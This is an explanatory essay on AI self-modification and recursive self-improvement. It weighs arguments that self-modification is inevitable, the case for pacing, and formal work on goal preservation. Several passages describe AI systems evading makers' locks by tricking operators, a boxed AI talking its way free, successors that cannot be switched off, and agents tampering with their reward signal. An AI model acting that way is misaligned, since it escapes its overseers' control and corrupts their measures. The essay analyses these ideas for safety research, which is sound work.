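# Arguments for designing around AI self-modification instead of trying to prevent it

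## What self-modification is, and the argument in outline

Self-modification is any change an AI system makes to its own instructions, tools, code, learned parameters or goals. The term also covers a system that builds a successor to replace it. Self-modifying software is old, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called it common and well understood, citing examples such as computer viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. The newer development is AI that writes software well enough to do much of the work of making AI.

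Some writers conclude that AI systems will eventually modify and improve themselves whatever anyone decides, so people should focus on giving those systems reasons to benefit humans. Others deny that self-improvement is inevitable and want to ban it or slow it down. Both camps use "self-modification" for an agent that writes itself a reminder and for a machine that designs its own replacement, and much of their disagreement depends on which of these a writer means.

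### What an AI system can change

Most of today's self-modifying systems are agents. An agent is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers called weights. A scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code lets the model run commands, read the results and carry on with a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, describes an agent as A = (S, H, θ), where S is the agent's memory, skills, tools and context, H is the control code and workflow, and θ is the weights. Each task produces a record of what the agent did and feedback on how it went. An update mechanism uses these to propose a new version of A, which either replaces the old version or is discarded.

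The shallowest form of self-modification changes stored instructions. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails at a task because its request to another program contains a date in the wrong format. A second component reads the log, finds the cause, and saves a short lesson in plain words. When a similar task comes up, the system finds the lesson and gives it to the model along with the new request. The model's weights don't change, and a person could open the file and delete the lesson.

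Changes to the scaffold go further. Zhou and colleagues survey systems including Live-SWE-agent, which writes itself new tools while fixing a bug, and Gödel Agent, which rewrites parts of its own control logic. An edit to the control code can affect every later task, even those unrelated to the task that prompted it. The survey finds that deeper changes are generally harder to trace and undo.

The weights are the layer below the scaffold. Training changes the weights θ in small steps, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where the loss L measures how badly the model is doing, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In systems such as SWE-RL, an agent attempts programming tasks, and feedback on its attempts is used to update its weights. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, says that whether a model trained this way modifies itself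 depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A model altered by an outside trainer has not modified itself. If "the system" includes the machinery that trains the model, the system does modify itself, though Koch adds that redrawing the boundary gives the model inside it no new power. An agent that starts a training run on a copy of its own weights is a clearer case of self-modification, because the run is the agent's own action.

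Goals are harder to locate. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, listed several forms that a goal might take inside a machine, from a line of readable text to knowledge spread through the whole system. In the training formula, the nearest thing to a goal is L, which determines what counts as doing better. If an agent that runs its own training edits the scoring script so that fast code earns more than correct code, every later step pushes the weights towards a different end. A goal can also shift while its wording stays the same. Turchin's example is a robot that is ordered to remove all spheres from a room and concludes that a human head is a sphere. He doubted that an AI would change its final goal on purpose, but he thought the goal could drift when the system had to re-encode it in a new architecture, and a system with a garbled goal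 would have no reason to restore the old one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the rule that generates the changes can itself be one of the parts the agent may rewrite.

Finally, a system can build a new model instead of modifying itself. It would choose the training data, write the code, start the training run and test the result, and the new model would take over the old one's job.

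### Why writing code is enough, in principle

Agents consist largely of code, and coding agents also write it, which Zhou and colleagues call a dual role. An agent with the right file permissions can edit its own control program like any other repository, and it can write and launch a training script like any other program. The main obstacle is access, along with the computing power needed for a large training run.

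Most of what coding agents do is still not self-modification. An agent that repairs a customer's website changes the website, not itself. Zhou and colleagues count a change as self-modification only if it occurs in the agent itself, comes from the agent's own experience, is used again later, and measurably improves later work. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, doesn't meet this definition as long as the algorithms it improves are for someone's task and aren't part of AlphaEvolve. Requiring measured improvement is stricter than the ordinary meaning of self-modification, and arguably too strict for safety purposes, because it excludes changes that make the agent worse. For example, an agent can draw a wrong general lesson from one lucky fix and then apply it for months.

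Turchin named three conditions for a system to begin improving itself: it has a model of itself, it can read and write its own source code, and it concludes that its goal calls for self-improvement. A machine might reach that conclusion alone, for instance by judging itself too weak for its task, but Turchin also thought reckless owners might tell it to become a superintelligence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain also describes self-improvement as something people request. They ask a current AI to make a better AI, "a child, by analogy", then ask the child to do the same.

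An AI that builds a successor is doing something close to editing itself. Yampolskiy pointed out that a system which keeps improving its own code will end up replacing most of it, so it is unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested thinking of such a system as creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Turchin reached a similar conclusion by considering the engineering. A program that rewrites its own core while running may crash, so it is safer to build a new copy and start that, but the old version may then be unable to switch the new one off. He called this the "parent and child" problem. In both cases, an overseer needs to know whether the resulting system pursues the original's goals, whether anyone has checked, and whether anyone can reverse the change. A safeguard that covered only self-editing would miss the creation of successors, which is the case that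 worries people most.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

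Good favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But he added the condition, which many later quotations omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument concerns what follows if somebody builds a machine that outdoes humans at everything, and he gives no reason to think that this is inevitable.

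The step from "could design better machines" to an intelligence explosion also needs an assumption about returns. In a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Yampolskiy reports, enough generations lead to superintelligence if each system can make a slightly more capable one and gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design the next system. Without proportionate gains, progress can stall. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. It might gain perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the program would level off about 24% faster than it began, however many times it ran. Yampolskiy therefore reserves "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would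 qualify, but buying more of the same kind would not.

People now apply the word "recursive" to almost any use of AI in AI research, which is why the policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, split it in two in a November 2026 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion is a technology serving as a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. Strong recursion is a technology planning and carrying out the development of its own successor autonomously. Weak recursion is the historical norm, on Ball's account, and strong recursion has never happened. The line between them runs through the question of who sets the tasks. A laboratory where AI does nearly all the work, on problems that people chose, is still on the weak side of it. (Ball wants laws that keep humans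 in control of how AI develops its successors, and opposes a ban on weak recursion.)

AI systems have not reached full autonomous self-improvement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote "We are not there yet" in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and called RSI "not inevitable". But AI already does much of the work of AI development. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and people's remaining advantage lay mainly in choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Human researchers still ran the process, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to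 speed up its own development?* (2026), though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In Ball's terms, there is a great deal of weak recursion but so far hardly any evidence of strong recursion.

### The argument, step by step

The case for designing around self-modification comes down to five steps.

1. The capability for AI systems to modify themselves is already widely spread.
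2. Nobody can hold back what is both widely spread and profitable.
3. So self-modification will happen.
4. People can shape the goals or the incentives of a self-modifying system beforehand.
5. So effort should go into shaping such systems, and not into stopping them.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the inevitability claim. Step 5, the shaping strategy, does not follow from step 3 alone. Earthquakes are inevitable, but that is a reason to have building codes only because engineers know how to build houses that survive them. If nobody knew how, it would be a reason to live somewhere else. Similarly, if people cannot shape a self-modifying system in a way that lasts, then step 3 is bad news, and the sensible responses might be delay or defence. Everything practical in the conclusion comes from step 4, a technical and institutional claim that needs its own evidence, separate from facts such as how many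 laptops can run a coding agent.

Steps 3 and 4 together do not fully support the words "instead of stopping them." Something inevitable can still be delayed, and the extra years are worth having if shaping is possible but difficult. The argument therefore also needs the judgment that a given amount of effort does more good in shaping than in slowing. Even someone who thinks a ban is perfectly feasible can want to know how to build systems whose goals survive modification, in case the ban fails.

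The differences between the layers weaken the first half of the argument. Step 1 is easiest to defend for stored instructions and scaffolds, and Zhou and colleagues found that practical products favour these shallow, inspectable kinds of change. The outcome people fear is a highly capable system that builds a more capable successor, which takes far more than a text file and a script. An argument that starts with agents editing their own notes and ends with machines designing their own replacements switches to a different capability around step 2, unless it also shows that the deeper capability spreads in the same way.

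The meaning of "inevitable" can also shift within an argument, because the word has at least three readings. One is that someone will eventually build AI that modifies itself. This is hard to deny, and it has already happened for the shallow layers, but it leaves open who does it, when, and with how capable a system, all of which policy might affect.

Another reading is a forecast that the leading laboratories will do it soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Forecasts of this kind describe what happens if nobody steps in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed than most, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away,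 but he also wrote a few lines later that "We could stop the labs."

The strongest reading is that no feasible law, treaty or agreement between companies would prevent self-modification. Only this reading makes attempts at prevention pointless, and it doesn't follow from a short timeline or from the near-certainty that someone will do it one day. Zittrain's view shows how easy it is to confuse the readings. He thinks there might be ways to reverse course even after machines could improve themselves, but that people might be collectively unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer so much. That is a prediction about what people will want. It may well be right, but people can change their minds, and a campaign for a ban tries to persuade them to.

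Step 4 also allows for either internal goals or external incentives. Internal goals are what developers build or train a system to pursue. External incentives are what the system gains or loses through law, trade or the behaviour of other agents, whatever its goals are. For example, if an AI agent trades for a bank, its developers can train it to care about not deceiving clients, or the market can shut out any agent caught deceiving them. A careful bank would want both. Zittrain means the external route when he describes a form of coexistence built on "structures and incentives" for AI systems to behave cooperatively.

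The two routes fail in different ways once a system can change itself. The system might rewrite an internal goal, or garble it while rewriting something else, so this route depends on goal preservation, the tendency of a goal-directed system to keep its current goals as it changes itself. The system can't edit an external incentive by modifying itself, but the incentive works only while someone else can give or withhold something the system needs, and each more capable successor may need less from others. Zittrain compares this situation to that of his dog, which doesn't want him to leave the house without it in the morning but hasn't worked out how to stop him.

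## The case that self-modification cannot be prevented

People who think that nobody can stop AI systems from modifying themselves give four reasons. Rivals will build such systems if anyone holds back. Self-modification uses ordinary programming tools, so a law has nothing separate to forbid. A capable system with a goal will get around whatever its makers put in its way. And slowing the work down only delays self-modification. A reader can accept one reason and reject the rest, and they rule out different things. For example, the argument about rivals concerns whether people will build such a system, while the argument about goals assumes that one already exists.

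### Rivals will do it anyway

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gives the best-known version of the argument from competition. Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

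Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He thought every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Besides AI in the usual sense, he listed vast computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain as routes to the Singularity, so a ban on one route would leave others open.

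Vinge argued that if the Singularity is technically possible, no human decision will prevent it. He allowed that it might be impossible, in which case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose that ten developers could build a self-improving system and each is 90% likely to refrain. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With thirty developers it is about 4%. But developers who sign an agreement and can check on one another don't decide independently, because each has a reason to refrain as long as the others do. Vinge assumed, with little argument, that rivals could not reach such an agreement. The number of developers also depends on what they are trying to do. Anyone with a laptop can let an agent edit its own scaffold, but only a handful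 of companies can train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

Up to a point, those companies behave as Vinge expected. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that every week of holding back gives a company's rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. But in 2026 it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. A company will apparently pause alone for a few weeks, but Vinge's reasoning suggests that it won't do so for much longer.

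Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo on a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. This is good evidence that competition drives the work but poor evidence that the work is inevitable, because people who would stop if everyone had to are not an obstacle to a rule requiring it.

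Distrust is a more serious obstacle. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, though it judged the company's leaders sincere. A rival that suspects a trick will want inspections, and an agreement without them is worth little to either side.

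Something close to a counterexample came the same month, when the American government blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira took this as proof that governments can pause AI, though he also called the episode a "clown show" and conceded that it took no account of China or of a treaty. The block does refute the claim that governments will never act. But it doesn't test Vinge's claim that when one government acts, somebody else goes ahead, because it covered only one company's model.

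Vinge also argued that confining a superhuman machine is "intrinsically impractical". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed holding such machines behind physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked at home, able to exchange only a little data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

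Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind because of competition. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would favour the dangerous version. The same argument applies to shaping self-modifying systems. If a system that cares about humans is slower or weaker than one that doesn't, competition will defeat the careful design as well as a ban. Anyone who relies on Vinge to dismiss bans therefore has to show that shaping puts a developer at a much smaller disadvantage than abstaining does.

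Vinge still thought people could influence what happened. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote, comparing the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He argued that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes more likely than others. This is an early form of the shaping strategy, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He suggested using computers to make humans more intelligent, for instance through teams of people and machines, and had hoped this would prove clearly safer. By the end of the paper he was sure only that the idea deserved consideration, because enhancing individuals might create a sinister elite, and a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

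### No separate activity to forbid

According to the argument from diffusion, no one can define what a ban on self-improvement would cover, because making AI mostly involves writing software and the tools for that are everywhere. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a technical essay from 2026, lists some of the jobs involved: coordinating training runs, cleaning data, making a finished model respond faster, writing new tests and building the set-up for safety experiments. A coding agent does these jobs the same way it does any other. The essay calls the boundary between AI that writes product code and AI that speeds up AI research "porous". An inspector who watched an agent make a data-loading script run twice as fast could not tell from the script whether it was for a bank's fraud detector or the agent's own successor.

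Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, gives a language model the code for training a small language model and tells it to keep tinkering. The model reads the code, looks for ideas on the web, and writes and runs experiments until it stops making progress or the money runs out. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* (2026), a blogger describes using it to improve a phone app that detects a heartbeat by filming a fingertip. Overnight, it did better than the blogger had in months of coding by hand. The same tool can therefore automate AI research and improve heart-rate apps, so a law against it would restrict both uses.

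A narrower rule might let an agent write any code as long as it never replaces part of itself. Such a rule would not cover an agent that builds a successor, or one that leaves its program unchanged but improves the data and rules of thumb the program uses.

By contrast, a broad rule against using AI to improve AI would also forbid work that nearly everyone wants. Dean Ball points out in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that every frontier company's safety plans depend on AI. The companies use it to monitor other AI agents for misbehaviour, to strengthen their security, and to study how models work and how to align them.

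These are strong objections to a ban on tools, but a legislature could write a different kind of law. The kind Ball favours, which keeps humans in control of succession, would regulate who makes the decisions, so it could apply whichever program wrote the code. For example, it might require a person to set the aims of each large training run and to approve each new model. There would still be something to forbid, although the law would be hard to draft well, since a manager who approves everything without reading it has only nominal control.

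The argument also treats programming as the whole of AI development. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Hindustan Times adds more mundane tasks, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The blogger who admired Autoresearch stressed that it uses the best available model to improve, at most, a "toy version of itself". Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

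Whether a frontier model can be prevented from training its own replacement depends largely on whether the other things it needs are as easy to get as the code. Similarly, nobody could ban welding to stop people from building private submarines, but a submarine also needs a shipyard, which is hard to hide.

### The system's own motives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-improvement is one of them. Someone who has built a capable system and wants it to stay as it is would therefore have to counteract that drive. The argument assumes only that the system has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it, so it applies to neural networks and theorem provers alike.

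In the published version of the paper, Omohundro (2008) explains the drive to self-improve by how long the changes last. An ordinary action helps once, but a better algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards. His example is a robot whose goal is to win games of chess. To illustrate with numbers that are not his, suppose the robot wins ten games a day and could spend one day on an upgrade that would raise this to eleven. It would give up ten wins that day, make them up over the next ten days, and gain an extra win every day after that. In general, an upgrade that requires giving up c wins and adds g wins a day is worth making if the robot expects to keep playing for more than c/g days afterwards. A robot that expects to play for years will find many upgrades worth making, even though nobody gave it any interest in self-improvement.

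A robot's makers might try to stop it from modifying itself by locking up its hardware and keeping its machine code out of reach. Omohundro argued that the robot would treat these barriers as problems to solve in pursuit of its goal. It could study and alter the software it runs on or, if that failed, persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. The makers would then close the gap and the robot would look for another, leading to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures".

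Designers might instead work from inside and give the system something like a revulsion at changing its own code. Omohundro thought this easy to do for any one kind of self-improvement. But other changes would still help the system reach its goal, and it would look for a way to get the benefit without triggering the revulsion. It might build a separate, improved version of itself. It might put a new algorithm into an outside "assistant" and call on it whenever it needs that kind of calculation, or hire somebody else to do the work. It might also build an interpreted layer, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. The system could then rewrite those instructions as often as it liked without triggering the revulsion, because the machine code underneath would stay the same.

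Today's agents have a close counterpart to the interpreted layer, since they can rewrite their notes and tools while their weights stay fixed. People built agents this way for convenience, so the design isn't evidence that they have a drive to modify themselves. It does show that a system whose bottom layer is frozen can still improve a lot through changes to the layers above.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk from March 2008, is blunter than the paper. He compared the constraints to a game of whacking moles and called it "really a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves. "I think it is better to just accept it," he said, and went on to urge that people make sure self-improving systems behave as they want. That is the move from inevitability to shaping, made in a few sentences. (He also called self-improvement a force of nature,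 on the evidence that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion a year, which is hard to take seriously as an argument about machines.)

Omohundro's paper is more careful, saying that a system can get round its internal restrictions in endless ways "unless they are formulated extremely carefully", which makes prevention difficult but still possible. If nobody can write an aversion to self-improvement that a clever system won't evade, it's fair to ask whether shaping the system's goals would fare better, since it might also evade a concern for human welfare. The best reply is that an aversion to self-improvement opposes everything else the system is trying to do, so each new ability gives it another way round the aversion. The system would use those same abilities to serve a concern for human welfare, if that concern really is among its goals. If the concern is only added on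 top of some other goal, it is another restriction to get round.

Omohundro's reasoning also assumes a system with lasting goals and some freedom to act. By the c/g calculation, a chess robot with three days left to play has no reason to spend a day on an upgrade that needs ten days to make up the lost time. Many of today's agents are in roughly the same position because they work on a task for some hours and then stop. They may still write a tool that saves time within the task, but self-improvement benefits a system much more when it has a long future. An agent that can't spend money or start new programs will also struggle to hire an outside agency. But customers pay for agents that can do these things and work for longer, so developers are steadily creating the conditions Omohundro assumed. He may also be wrong about the motive, since Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*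 that an improved AI would be a threat to the original.

Even if Omohundro was right, he showed only that people can't build a powerful goal-directed system and then keep it from improving. They could still decide not to build it. Vinge's argument about the prisoner is also limited to the difficulty of containment. A campaigner for a ban could accept both arguments in full, since the harder a system is to contain, the stronger the case for not building it. The conclusion that self-modification is inevitable also requires the claim that somebody will build such a system regardless. That claim depends on the argument about competition, including the doubts about whether rivals can agree.

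### Delay is not prevention

Much of the policy debate is now about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without stopping it. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that pacing would only delay an intelligence explosion, because if AI sets one off at some level of ability, slower progress still reaches that level. He estimated that halving the pace would move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. Smith quotes Vinge on this point but is slightly more hopeful, since he thinks people could manage a slowdown if they were frightened enough.

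The calculation is simple. If the threshold is T years away at full speed and progress runs at a fraction r of that speed, it takes T/r years to arrive, and the delay is T/r − T. Counting from the end of 2026, two years become four at half speed, which takes the date from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. Five years become ten, which takes it from about the start of 2032 to the start of 2037. The delay grows quickly as r falls:

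| Pace | Delay if the threshold is 2 years away | Delay if it is 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 2 years | 5 years |
| Quarter speed | 6 years | 15 years |
| Tenth of full speed | 18 years | 45 years |

Smith is right that slowing progress doesn't prevent self-modification, because any pace above zero only delays it. But he gets his "few extra years" by assuming that progress continues at half speed. At a tenth of full speed, the delay could last for most of a working life. It is unclear whether any government could hold progress to that pace, which would require many of the same controls as a halt.

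The formula also implies limits on what pacing can achieve. A given slowdown gains less time the nearer the threshold is, so those who expect an explosion soonest gain the least from it. Delaying the slowdown reduces the gain for the same reason. With five years to go, half speed from today gains five years, but half speed starting three years from now gains only two. The value of r must also apply to every developer. If one developer stays outside the agreement, nine months behind the leaders and working at full speed, the slowdown can gain at most nine months, whatever pace the others keep. The formula also assumes that everything slows together. Companies that kept stockpiling chips during the slowdown could make up some of the lost time when it ended.

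Smith allows that a delay of two to five years "isn't nothing" but calls it "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a catastrophe, good for time with loved ones and some new restaurants. Five more years for eight billion people seems worth a good deal more than that, even if nobody uses them for research, though the delay would also hold back any cures that better AI might bring. Mowshowitz looks at similar dates and draws the opposite conclusion, writing in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "We need more time." He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives that year.

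It also matters when the extra time comes. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought says it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging. The article cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by a factor of two to twenty. At twenty times the old pace, one year would bring twenty years' worth of change, and safety testers who needed six months for each new generation of models could not keep up. Slowing that year down would help them far more than slowing an ordinary one. Counting only the years added before the threshold leaves out this difference.

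Smith's argument is conditional, as Vinge's was, and his own newsletter has published a long attack on it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Smith, introducing the piece, called himself agnostic. If Naam is right, AI will keep helping to build better AI without any explosion, and Smith concedes that in a world of steady progress, pacing might give alignment research time to catch up. Pacing could then be worthwhile even if self-modification is unavoidable.

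In the world with an explosion, Smith has no more faith in alignment research than in pacing. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. He expects sudden, accelerating progress to outpace research on it immediately. Even if understanding of alignment exploded too, a superintelligent AI would be doing the research and would decide its own alignment. Smith therefore accepts that self-modification cannot be prevented but rejects the claim that people can design around it. In February, Smith (2026) had already described humanity's destiny as "(mostly) out of our hands" in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*.

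Anyone who uses Smith's case against pacing to argue for shaping has to answer him on this point. Omohundro's account of goals suggests an answer, which is that a system settling its own alignment would have to judge by the goals it already holds. People would lose their influence once the process was under way, but they would already have chosen the goals of the system that began it. This answer works only if those goals last through every later change.

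## Designing goals that survive self-modification

Omohundro gave a reason to expect that a self-improving system would keep its original goals. A system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self also pursues it, so the system has an incentive not to change that goal.

Suppose a program manages a forest with the goal of keeping the trees standing, and it is offered an upgrade that would make it pursue timber sales instead. The upgraded program would consider its own results a success, but the current program makes the decision, and it judges the upgrade by what would happen to the trees. It therefore has reason to refuse, just as most parents would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children, even if it would also make their lives quieter.

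If this goal-preservation argument is right, developers need to give a system a good goal only once, and the system will preserve it even through changes that no outsider can follow. This approach appeals to people who have given up on prevention, because it would work even if nobody stayed in control of the system.

### Which agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument mathematically and finds that it holds for some designs but not others.

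In this model, an agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step, and a utility function u gives the result a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize its total score, but later scores count for less. A score k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent that scored 1 at every step would have a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

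In this model, an agent's every action includes both a move in the world and a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. In another version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule by which it selects actions. It can choose any function at any step, including keeping its current one. No real system has this much freedom to modify itself, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also covers more limited ones.

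What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it works out the value Q of an action. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)].
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)].
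- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have after the change: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)].

Here E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything after the present step, calculated the same way. π is the agent's present policy, and πₜ₊₁ is its policy at the next step.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the maximum score. As an illustration, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 a step, so keeping the goal is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the rewrite, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it moves at random and earns 0.1 a step by the original scoring.

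| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it counts the maximum score it will later give itself under the new one. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess whether or not it rewrites its goal, so it may ruin its own play by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a rewrite would lead to one more good move and then bad chess forever, and because it still cares about chess when it decides, it keeps its goal.

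Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds in general for a realistic agent that starts with the best possible policy, provided that neither its beliefs nor its utility function depend on the modifications themselves. Whatever changes the agent makes, its policy at every later step chooses actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the original policy would have chosen. The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse in even one situation that might come up next, the agent would foresee this and, judging by its present goal, expect a lower total than if it stayed as it was. An agent that picks the best action therefore won't adopt that policy. Any policy it does adopt is as good as the original, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

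The conclusion is that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. Developers of such an agent don't have to forbid or punish self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends largely on how a realistic agent is defined. Such an agent knows exactly what each modification will do to it, and Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as the next step for research. They also warn that agents built to maximise their score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to change the score. The theorem protects only the utility function, not the information that goes into it, so a realistic chess agent wouldn't rewrite its goal but might still tamper with the chess program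 to make it report wins.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

A cautious designer might want an agent to change itself only when it can prove that the change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such an agent. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, which needn't be very good, and a second program that searches for proofs. The second program works from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each computation uses, what is known about the environment, the utility function, and the machine's own starting code.

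The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for something better, so the machine accepts a small gain only if it has proved that waiting would be worse.

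The starting goal therefore governs every rewrite. To replace its goal with "return 1", a chess-playing Gödel machine would first have to prove that doing so wins more games of chess. However, the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem there may be improvements that it could never prove, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber answers that people couldn't do much in such a case either. This answer is hard to accept, because people routinely adopt better software based on tests.

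Proof runs into a deeper problem when the reasoner itself is being replaced. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, studied this using what they called tiling agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes these as agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. The original agent needs a reason to trust that the later ones will keep to its goal.

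Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal logic T, that the action achieves its goal. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the reason for building a successor is that it will think of things the agent hasn't. So it tries a general argument:

1. The successor will act only after proving in T that its action achieves the goal.
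2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor's actions will achieve the goal.

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving step 2. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) sets out the theorem for any logic at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic: if T proves "if X is provable in T, then X is true", then T proves X. A logic that could prove step 2 for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. If T is consistent, it can prove step 2 only for statements it can already prove, so the agent has to work out each of the successor's actions for itself.

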